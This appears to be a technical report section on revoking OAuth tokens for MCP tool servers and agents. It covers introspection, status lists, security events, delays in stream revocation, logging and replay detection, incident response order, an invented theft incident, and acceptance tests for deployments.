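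Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the revocation endpoint mainly for cleaning up abandoned tokens and state that it isn't generally meant as a defence against theft. It can still help after a theft, because anyone who finds a public client's refresh token in a leaked file can cancel it with just the token and the client ID. A thief can do this too, but gains little from locking the user out. A fake revocation endpoint is more dangerous, since clients would send it working tokens. Clients should therefore take the endpoint's address only from metadata whose issuer they have checked.

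#### What one request cancels in practice

The standard leaves much of what revocation does to the server's policy, and products differ. The table draws on documentation from two login software companies, Ping Identity (*/oauth2/token/revoke*) and Connect2id (*OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*), as well as the email service Resend (*Revoke Token*) and the print management service ezeep (*Token Revocation*).

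| Service | What the client sends | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Ping Identity | Refresh token | All tokens from that grant |
| Connect2id | Either token | All of the client's tokens for that user, and the stored consent |
| Resend | Refresh token | All tokens from that grant |
| ezeep | Refresh token | That token and possibly others from the grant, but no access tokens |

An operator might give each worker its own grant to be able to stop one without stopping the others. This works with Ping Identity, where revoking each grant takes a separate request, but with Connect2id, revoking one worker's token stops every worker that uses the same client ID for the same user.

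At ezeep, an access token can remain valid for up to an hour after the client revokes its refresh token. According to the documentation, the client should not use the access token during that time, but this instruction does not stop a thief from using it.

### How the tool server finds out

A revocation request goes to the authorization server, but the tool server accepts or refuses the access token. Information about the revocation can reach the tool server in three main ways.

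#### Introspection

With introspection, the tool server asks about a token when a client presents it. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, the standard also known as RFC 7662, describes the exchange:

1. The tool server sends the token to the authorization server and authenticates itself, so that strangers can't use the endpoint to test guessed tokens.
2. The authorization server checks everything that applies, including expiry, revocation and whether this tool server may accept the token.
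3. It replies with `"active": true`, usually along with details such as the user and scope, or with `"active": false` alone.

The negative reply doesn't include a reason. A tool server also gets this reply when it lacks permission to query a token, so a configuration mistake can look as if someone had revoked every token at once.

Introspection works for JSON Web Tokens as well as opaque ones. A tool server can therefore check signatures locally for ordinary reads and use introspection only before it deletes something or moves money. If one call in twenty requires introspection, the 1,000 queries a second in the earlier example of 10,000 agents fall to 50.

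#### Token Status Lists

A status list lets a tool server check for revocation without asking the authorization server about each token. The authorization server assigns every token a position in a long list of bits and puts that position and the list's address in the token. To revoke the token, it changes the bit at that position and publishes a new signed list. The tool server periodically downloads the list, verifies its signature and looks up the token's bit when the token arrives.

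At one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. Checking the list also doesn't reveal to the authorization server which token a client has just used. But a tool server that downloads the list every five minutes can be five minutes out of date, so the list adds little for tokens that expire after ten minutes.

#### Security events

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one provider notify another when something happens to an account. The receiver subscribes to events about certain users. When an administrator ends a user's session, for instance, the sender signs a short message that names the user and the event, and delivers it over HTTPS. The receiver verifies the signature and decides what to do. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events for sessions and credentials.

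An event message can arrive within seconds, but the receiver doesn't have to cancel anything in response. An employer that relies on these events should find out which ones a tool vendor accepts and whether they end OAuth grants or only browser sessions. Global Token Revocation, a draft by Aaron Parecki, is more direct because it lets an identity provider or security tool send a user's identifier to the authorization server as an instruction to revoke all of that user's tokens.

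The status of the three IETF drafts in the table comes from the working group's document list, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, as of mid-June 2026.

| Mechanism | Standing |
|---|---|
| Revocation endpoint | Proposed Standard since August 2013 |
| Introspection | Proposed Standard since October 2015 |
| Token Status List | Draft 20, waiting for publication as an RFC but marked "blocked" |
| Shared Signals and CAEP | Final OpenID specifications since September 2025 |
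| Global Token Revocation | Individual draft of February 2026 |
| Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation | Individual draft of April 2026 |

MCP requires none of them.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

The delay before a revocation takes effect depends on how the tool server checks tokens. If the server checks a self-contained token only locally, the token keeps working until it expires. As with theft, that leaves half the token's lifetime on average and all of it at worst. If the server uses introspection, the delay depends on how long it caches the reply. The last column assumes a script that makes 50 calls a second.

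| How the tool server checks | Average delay | Longest delay | Calls in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally, 24-hour token | 12 hours | 24 hours | 4.3 million |
| Locally, 1-hour token | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 180,000 |
| Locally, 10-minute token | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 30,000 |
| Status list, downloaded every 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 15,000 |
| Introspection, cached for 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 3,000 |
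| Introspection on every call | Close to none | The time the authorization server's machines need to agree | Few |

Because clocks on different machines may disagree, some software libraries that check tokens locally also accept them for up to five minutes after expiry, so a ten-minute token can work for up to fifteen minutes.

The delays in the table apply when all the tool server's machines share a cache. If 20 machines each cache their own recent reply instead, a revoked token keeps working on at least one of them until the last reply expires. A thief whose requests reach all 20 can use the token for an average of 57 seconds after it is revoked, instead of 30.

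Caching also reduces the load. If the 10,000 agents each make six calls a minute to one server, a 60-second cache cuts the queries from 1,000 a second to about 167. Most companies that run both servers can handle this load, and a one-minute delay is short enough for most tools. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems turn the cache off, and forbids keeping a reply past the token's expiry time.

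### Streams that outlast the token

These delays apply to new requests. If a server checks the token only when a connection opens, a thief who connects before the revocation can keep receiving data afterward.

On 12 February 2025, the software-development platform GitLab (2025) fixed CVE-2025-1198, a flaw that could let someone with a revoked personal access token keep receiving streaming results. The results could arrive over connections kept open by ActionCable, which GitLab uses to send live updates. The flaw affected versions from 16.11 until the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. A GitLab employee found it, and the company rated its severity 4.2 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1198* (2025) lists no known exploitation.

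It was GitLab's second such repair in eleven weeks. In November 2024, Westerlund (2024) had announced a fix for a streaming endpoint that didn't invalidate revoked tokens, a flaw that also went back to version 16.11. Version 17.6.1 included that fix but still had the flaw repaired in February. A company that repairs one stream should therefore look for others that check tokens separately.

MCP servers can also keep streaming notifications and task results after a token is revoked. Closing the stream when its token expires limits this delay to the token's remaining lifetime. To shorten the delay, the server can recheck the token periodically. If it checks every minute but accepts introspection responses up to a minute old, the stream can continue for almost two minutes after revocation. A server that receives revocation events can close the stream immediately if it has recorded which grant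 each stream belongs to.

Before a long-running task sends a message or changes a record, the server should confirm that the grant that authorized the task still exists.

### OpenPort's rule of immediate revocation

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that checks every request from agents to a company's application. Under the protocol, revoking a key or an integration must take effect immediately on all endpoints, including the one that lists the available tools, and so must a user's withdrawal of consent. The gateway must also record each refusal with a fixed reason code, so that investigators can see who tried to use a revoked key.

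Zhu and colleagues recommend opaque tokens that the gateway looks up on each request. They allow self-contained tokens only if these can be revoked immediately, so checking the signature and expiry is not enough. To test a gateway from outside, an operator revokes a key and then calls every endpoint with it. Each call, including the request for the tool list, should return a 401 error with a code such as `agent.token_invalid`.

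Version 0.1.0 of the reference software passed all 20 of its unit tests, which covered immediate revocation. This is limited evidence, because the software keeps its keys in the memory of a single program, where the next request sees any change. The tests don't measure what happens when a revocation has to reach many machines. The checks for complete audit records were still to come, and the list of items for the main conformance test, which other operators can run, didn't include revocation.

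The rule is realistic for OpenPort because one operator controls both the gateway and the keys. An MCP server that relies on an outside login service could meet it only by using token introspection on every call or by receiving reliable revocation events.

### From agent to MCP server to outside API

Suppose an agent uses an MCP server to read a customer database run by another company. Alice has approved both connections, so the agent has tokens for the MCP server, and the MCP server has its own tokens for the database's API. When Alice disconnects the agent, the client revokes its refresh token, and the authorization server that issued the token cancels the grant.

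The second grant, which the API's authorization server issued to the MCP server, is still active. Under RFC 7009, only the client that received a token can revoke it, so Alice's agent can't revoke the MCP server's token, which it never received. The agent will soon lose access, but anyone who has copied the API token from the MCP server's store can still read Alice's customer data. A thief who also has the refresh token and the MCP server's client credentials can keep reading it for as long as the second grant lasts.

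The MCP server therefore has to do the following:

1. Find the API tokens it stores for Alice.
2. Check whether another of her MCP clients still needs them. If so, keep the tokens but refuse requests from the disconnected agent.
3. Otherwise, send the API's refresh token to that API's revocation endpoint, using the MCP server's own client credentials.
4. Retry if the request fails, and delete the stored tokens only after it succeeds.
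5. Stop Alice's remaining tasks and streams from that agent, and clear any cached data.

To revoke Alice's API tokens when she disconnects an agent, the tool server needs a way to detect the disconnection. If the operator runs its own authorization server, the two servers can share a database. With an outside login service, introspection isn't enough, because the tool server normally checks a token only when a client presents it, and a disconnected agent makes no more calls. The login service then has to send an event when Alice disconnects. As a fallback, the tool server can revoke API tokens that no client has used for a set time, such as 30 days.

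Delays can add up along the chain. Suppose Alice disconnects at 10:00, the MCP server checks ten-minute tokens locally, and the API issues one-hour access tokens that nobody can revoke. At 10:09 a thief with the agent's token makes a call, and the server gets a new API token to answer it. That token works until 11:09. The worst-case delay is the sum of the two lifetimes, or 70 minutes. If the server had learned of the disconnection and revoked its refresh token at 10:00, the last API token would have expired by 11:00.

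Token exchange avoids some of this clean-up, because the MCP server can request a short-lived API token for each job instead of storing a refresh token. But unless the authorization server links the API token to the client's token, revoking the client's token leaves the API token valid until it expires.

If Alice instead cancels the second grant at the database company, the agent can still call the MCP server, but tools that need the API will fail. The server should then notify the agent that the API connection has ended, so it doesn't keep retrying.

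### Central control through the identity provider

An employer with hundreds of staff can't easily find and cancel every grant its staff have approved. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves approval from each employee to the company's identity provider. According to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026), the extension reached stable status in June 2026, with Okta as the first supported identity provider and support in Claude and VS Code.

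The employee logs in to the MCP client through the company as usual, and the client keeps the resulting proof of login. Access to a tool server then takes three steps:

1. The client sends the proof of login to the identity provider and names the MCP server it wants to use. The provider checks company policy, such as the employee's group or role.
2. If the policy allows access, the provider signs an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. This is a short-lived statement that this user may reach this server through this client.
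3. The client presents the ID-JAG to the MCP server's authorization server, along with its own credentials, and receives an ordinary access token.

The employee sees no consent page for the tool server, but *ID JWT Authz Grant* (Parecki, 2026), a later version of the draft behind the extension, lets the authorization server narrow or refuse the access. The draft is still changing. That version, number 04, dates from May 2026, and the documentation of one software library, Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, already refers to number 06.

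The Agentic AI Foundation argues that asking each user to consent is the wrong model for company access to outside applications. The Vercel theft supports this view, since an employee's approval gave an outside product broad access to company data. However, a mistake in a central policy can affect every employee at once, with no consent page to alert them to it.

#### What the identity provider can withdraw

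Revoking an employee's access at the identity provider immediately stops all clients from getting new access tokens. Model Context Protocol says that revocation takes effect immediately across all clients, but access tokens already in use may keep working. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the guide for the official Python SDK, explains that the identity provider withdraws access by refusing the next ID-JAG. There is no refresh token, so the client must request a new ID-JAG whenever its access token expires.

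In the guide's example, the ID-JAG and the access token each last five minutes. A client that redeems its ID-JAG immediately loses access at most five minutes after the provider starts refusing its requests. If someone redeems an ID-JAG just before it expires, the delay can reach ten minutes, although a thief would also need the client's credentials. The example ID-JAG in the IETF draft lasts 1,000 seconds, which would raise the maximum delay to almost 22 minutes.

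| What may still exist | After the identity provider withdraws access |
|---|---|
| Access token from an earlier ID-JAG | Works until it expires, unless the authorization server revokes it and the tool server checks |
| Refresh token, if the authorization server issued one anyway | Can keep producing access tokens |
| Grant that the employee approved before the company adopted the extension | Stays active |
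| The MCP server's own token for an outside API | Stays active |
| Static API key | Stays active |

A company that adopts the extension should therefore cancel the older grants. It should also ask each tool vendor to refuse ordinary logins for company accounts, because otherwise employees can still approve other clients themselves. The MCP server's API tokens need the same clean-up as in Alice's case. Parecki and colleagues note that the tool server has no direct trust relationship with the identity provider, so it has to be notified of a departure through its own authorization server or a separate event.

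Five-minute tokens also make every agent depend on the identity provider, so a ten-minute outage would stop them all. If 10,000 agents each use ten MCP servers continuously, the provider has to issue about 333 ID-JAGs a second. One-hour access tokens would reduce this to about 28 a second, but a departing employee's agent could then keep its access for up to an hour unless the tool servers check for revocation.

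## Detecting replay, responding and testing a deployment

An operator can revoke a stolen token only after noticing the theft. Reuse detection catches some stolen refresh tokens, but each request made with a stolen access token looks valid on its own. To find the thief's requests, the operator has to compare requests using logs that identify each token without containing it.

### What to log

The tool server should write an entry like this for every call, including those it refuses:

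```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:25:14Z",
  "token_hash": "5f2c91...",
  "grant": "g-7741",
  "client": "https://agent.example.com/client.json",
  "user": "https://auth.example.com|u-1182",
  "audience": "https://mcp.example.com/files",
  "address": "203.0.113.40",
  "tool": "read_file",
  "record": "doc-5520",
  "result": "ok"
}
```

The authorization server can log the same hash when it issues the token, so an investigator can match the two logs even if different companies run the servers. If an API key is short or predictable, the server should use a hash that also depends on a secret, because otherwise a thief who obtained the log could hash likely keys until one matched.

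An agent with ten-minute tokens produces up to 144 different hashes a day. The grant ID connects them, but MCP doesn't require one, so the operator may have to configure the authorization server to include it. Microsoft's Entra login service puts both kinds of identifier in its tokens. Each access token has its own `uti`, and all tokens from one login share a `sid`. An investigator can take the `sid` from the login records and search for it in the logs of Exchange, SharePoint and Teams. Microsoft says that before these identifiers existed, security staff had to combine several tables to follow an attack, often with limited accuracy.

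The authorization server should also log every renewal, with the token family, the network address and the result. The agent application should keep its own record of each tool call and the job that made it.

At 1,000 calls a second and 500 bytes an entry, the tool server's log grows by about 43 gigabytes a day before compression. Deleting entries after 30 days would save space but could erase the evidence of a breach before anyone discovers it. The *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet*, which proposes standard names for security events, cites an annual study in which companies took about 200 days on average to identify a breach.

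### Telling a thief from a busy agent

Many of the usual warning signs of token theft also occur in an agent's normal work. Microsoft's *Token theft playbook*, a guide for investigators, recommends attending immediately to unfamiliar sign-ins without a user present, but an agent renews its access this way all day. The playbook also lists mass file downloads, which are routine for an agent that indexes a company's documents.

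| What the logs show | How an honest agent could cause it | Value as a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Calls missing from the agent application's own record | Lost log entries or automatic retries | High |
| A bound token without a valid proof | A proxy that drops the DPoP header | High |
| A used refresh token after the grace period | A crash before the client saved the new one | High |
| One access token alternating between two unrelated networks | A hosted agent with several outgoing addresses | High for a desktop agent, low for a hosted one |
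| First use of a tool, or an unusual export | A new task from the user | Medium |
| A new address | Travel or a new cloud machine | Low |
| Calls at night | A scheduled job | Low |
| A burst of calls | Parallel workers | Low |

The order of the addresses is more informative than a new address alone. When a user takes a laptop from the office to a café, calls from the office stop and calls from the café begin. If a thief is using the token at the same time as the client, calls from the two networks alternate.

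If the real agent is idle, its calls don't alternate with the thief's. The operator can still look for calls that the agent application didn't record, but this requires both the tool server's log and the application's. A vendor whose tools serve other companies' agents usually has only its own log. Neither method works against a thief who controls the agent itself, for example through a stolen Claude session, because the calls come from the usual address and appear in the application's log.

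For servers that still use session IDs, PolicyLayer's *Session hijacking in HTTP MCP* recommends an alert when two clients are active on one ID. PolicyLayer, which sells an MCP gateway, also considers a stream opened from an address that didn't start the session to be a strong signal. That seems too confident for laptops, which change address whenever they change networks.

Microsoft and PolicyLayer don't give error rates for these signals, and there seem to be no published measurements for agent traffic. Even a fairly accurate rule can produce too many alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents, each with its own grant, and a rule wrongly flags 1% of grants each day. Security staff would get 100 false alarms a day, or about 3,000 for every real theft if there is one theft a month. Requiring two signals with the same error rate would reduce this to one false alarm a day if the signals were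 independent, but a travelling employee may change both network and working hours on the same day.

Operators can run a detection rule over their own logs from last month to see how often it would have raised an alarm. Most of those alarms will be false. To test whether the rule catches a theft, they can copy a test token to a machine on another network, make some calls with it and measure how long the alert takes.

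### The order of response

1. **Stop renewal.** Block the affected client or user at the authorization server, and pause the agent so it doesn't log in again. A single setting can do this while a script is still cancelling thousands of grants one by one.
2. **Revoke the grants.** Include the MCP server's own grants at outside APIs if the thief could have reached those tokens. Tool servers that check tokens locally also need a list of grant IDs to refuse until the last access token has expired.
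3. **Close streams and stop tasks.** They may continue after the server starts refusing new calls.
4. **Replace every secret the token could read.** If the operator does this while the thief still has access, the thief may be able to read the new secrets too.
5. **Restore access.** Do this only after cleaning the computer or server from which the thief took the token, and after removing anything the thief added, such as mail-forwarding rules or new API keys.

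CISA's *Block and Reissue Tokens* (2025) also puts revocation first. It states that servers can't invalidate self-contained tokens because they aren't stored in a server database, but a list of refused grants has the same effect at any tool server that checks it. CISA recommends tracing the source of the theft, since an attacker who could steal one token can probably steal the next.

The order changes if the thief can create new tokens or logins. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) advises replacing the certificates of a company's own login server before revoking refresh tokens, presumably because a thief with the old signing key could forge another login. A stolen database password can also do damage on its own, so the operator should disable it immediately if the business can tolerate the interruption, and create a replacement after step 3.

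Delaying the response to a stolen agent token to gather information about the attacker is rarely worth the risk, because a script can make thousands of calls in a minute. Good logs already contain most of the evidence. Microsoft notes, however, that gathering information is sometimes more important than responding immediately.

Step 3 usually requires the operator to write code. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) lists the ways a notification stream can end, and neither token expiry nor revocation is among them. The Python SDK's guide, also called *Subscriptions*, explains that the server checks who may listen only when the stream opens, so the operator has to close it. The SDK has a function that closes every user's streams at once, which is acceptable in an emergency because clients with valid tokens can reconnect. In the Ruby SDK, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notification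 Subscriptions*, a stream stays open until the client closes it or the server shuts down. An ordinary notification identifies the resource that changed but doesn't include its contents, so a stream left open usually reveals less than a working token. Streams that deliver task results can reveal much more.

These steps may involve three or four companies. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft guideline for US federal agencies, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) expect cloud providers and their customers to coordinate on logging and incident response in nearly every deployment. Before an incident, an operator should know whom to call at each company and what that person can cancel.

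### An invented incident

Nora's agent runs on her office computer at 01:00 each night and summarises documents from an outside file service. She logs in through her employer, but the file service's own authorization server issues the tokens. Access tokens last an hour, and the tool server checks them locally. Refresh tokens rotate, and after Monday night's job the computer holds an unused one, `R1`.

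| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Malware on Nora's computer copies `R1` |
| 09:20 | The thief redeems `R1` from a rented server and starts downloading files, renewing every hour from then on |
| 11:00 | An analyst sees 4,000 downloads under Nora's name and assumes that someone has her password |
| 11:10 | The company resets her password and two-factor login, and ends her browser sessions |
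| 11:20 | The thief renews as usual |
| 12:00 | The analyst finds no unfamiliar logins and closes the case |
| 13:00 | An engineer finds a database password in one of the files, replaces it and saves the new one in the same folder |
| 14:00 | The thief reads the new password and opens the database |
| Wednesday, 01:00 | The agent presents `R1`, and the authorization server revokes the grant |
| 01:20 | The thief's last access token expires |
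| 08:30 | Nora sees that the job failed and approves the agent again, and the malware copies the new refresh token |

The password reset had no effect on the thief, who never used the password. OAuth allows an authorization server to revoke refresh tokens after a password change, but here the password belongs to the employer's login system and the grant belongs to the file service. The login records showed nothing unusual at noon because renewing a token isn't a login.

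Wes (2026), in *The account stealing your data may not be human*, compares this mistake to closing the visible door while a reusable contractor badge stays active. The article, from the security newsletter AlphaHunt, recommends finding out which application or token had access, what it read and from where, and then proving that the revocation worked.

If the analyst had searched for the grant ID at 11:00, the 09:20 renewal from a rented server would have pointed to a stolen token. Revoking the grant at 11:10 would have ended the thief's access at 11:20, after two hours instead of 16. The engineer could then have replaced the database password safely, and someone would have examined Nora's computer before she approved the agent again. The thief would still have kept the files downloaded before 11:20.

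### Acceptance tests

The tests below need two test users, Alice and Bob, and a client that lets the tester see its tokens. Before each test, the tester should make the same request with valid credentials and confirm that it works. Each test should then change only one thing. For example, editing the expiry time inside a token also breaks its signature, so a refusal wouldn't show that the server checks expiry.

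| Test | Action | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired token | Keep a real token until it has expired, plus any allowance for clock differences, and call a tool | 401 | The server ignores expiry or caches its checks for too long |
| Token for another server | Use a valid token that the same authorization server issued for a different service | 401 | The server doesn't check the audience, so a token stolen elsewhere works here |
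| Used refresh token | Exchange `R1` for `R2`, wait until the grace period ends, present `R1`, then try `R2` | Both fail | If `R1` works, there is no effective rotation. If only `R2` works, a thief who renews first keeps access |
| Two simultaneous refreshes | Send `R1` twice at the same moment | With a grace period, both replies contain the same tokens. Without one, the server revokes the family | Two different working successors let a thief and a client renew separately without an alarm |
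| Token after revocation | Revoke the grant, then call a harmless tool every second | 401 within the agreed delay | The tool server doesn't learn of the revocation, or learns too late |
| Bound token without its key | Send the token as an ordinary bearer token, then with a proof signed by another key | 401 both times | The server accepts a copied token as if it had no binding |
| Another user's state handle | As Bob, use Alice's handle, then an invented one | The same error for both, and no change to Alice's data | Bob can reach Alice's data or learn that it exists |
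| Open stream after revocation | Subscribe to a resource, revoke the grant, wait for the agreed delay, then change the resource | No notification, and the server has closed the stream | The server checks access only when a stream opens |

Some services, such as Ory, deliberately return different successor tokens during a grace period. The operator then has to decide whether to accept that risk.

The result of two simultaneous refreshes depends on timing, so one passing test is weak evidence that the server handles them correctly. If a flaw appears in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of revealing it and 300 have a 95% chance. The revocation test should also run long enough to reach every machine behind the load balancer.

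Operators who use the Python SDK should also subscribe as Bob to one of Alice's files and then change the file. By default, the SDK lets any caller watch any resource, so Bob would learn when the file changed even if he couldn't read it.

Afterwards, the operator should check that each refusal appears in the logs with the right reason, and search all the logs to confirm that none contains the test tokens.

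### What an outside assessor can test

| What the assessor has | What they can test |
|---|---|
| The server's address | Public metadata and the reply to a request without a token |
| Access tokens for both test users, but no contact with the authorization server | Expired token, token for another server, bound token without its key, another user's handle |
| An ordinary client registration and accounts at the authorization server | All eight tests, if the service supports the features involved |
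| Help from the operator | Logs, alerts and the cleanup of tokens for outside APIs |

For the second row, the operator must also supply a token for another service. An assessor can also run the two revocation tests without contacting the authorization server if the operator revokes the grant at an agreed time.

Public metadata can show that an authorization server offers revocation or DPoP, but not that the tool server enforces either. tobinsouth (2025), a developer on GitHub, proposed ten checks that don't need a bearer token, including checks of the 401 reply, the metadata and support for PKCE. Scanners that have no account can find servers without authentication, as the studies of public MCP servers did, but they can't test whether a revoked token still works.

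### What the existing MCP tests cover

The Model Context Protocol's official test suite, described in *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, can test both clients and servers. It tests a client by starting a server and recording what the client sends, and tests a server by connecting to it as a client. The client tests include OAuth logins.

Coverage for servers is much thinner. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a report from an independent MCP library, reproduces the official suite's reasons for leaving requirements out. As of June 2026, the suite didn't yet test servers as ones that require OAuth tokens, and its tests for authorization servers read only their metadata. mcpkit passed all 30 server scenarios, but these don't test how a server handles expired or stolen tokens.

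The word "pass" in the report's coverage table can also mislead, because it means only that the suite has a check for every requirement it doesn't exclude. The July guidance on refresh tokens is marked "pass" with one requirement tested and three excluded. The suite tests whether servers reject altered `requestState` values, but not whether they reject a value that belongs to another user or has already been used.

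pcarleton (2026), a member of the test project, proposed a larger set of server tests in January. Its 13 checks follow a successful login from the first 401 reply to an authorized call, without trying an expired, revoked or wrong-audience token. The proposal does include a fake authorization server with an introspection endpoint. A tester who controls that server could have it issue expired tokens, name the wrong audience or report a token as revoked, so it would be a good basis for the missing tests.

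Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* now requires test coverage before a change in protocol behaviour becomes final. Each rule must have a check or a documented exclusion. This requirement won't produce a revocation test while MCP has no revocation rule.

An industry event at a Gartner conference, due to begin on 7 December 2026, has similar gaps. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026) sets out tests of client identification, OAuth discovery and company-managed authorization. It includes no tests for token expiry, rotation, revocation or replay, and mutual TLS appears only as a way for clients to authenticate. A product needs only one ticked box in the final table to count as a successful participant, so a buyer should ask which box was ticked and run the eight tests separately.
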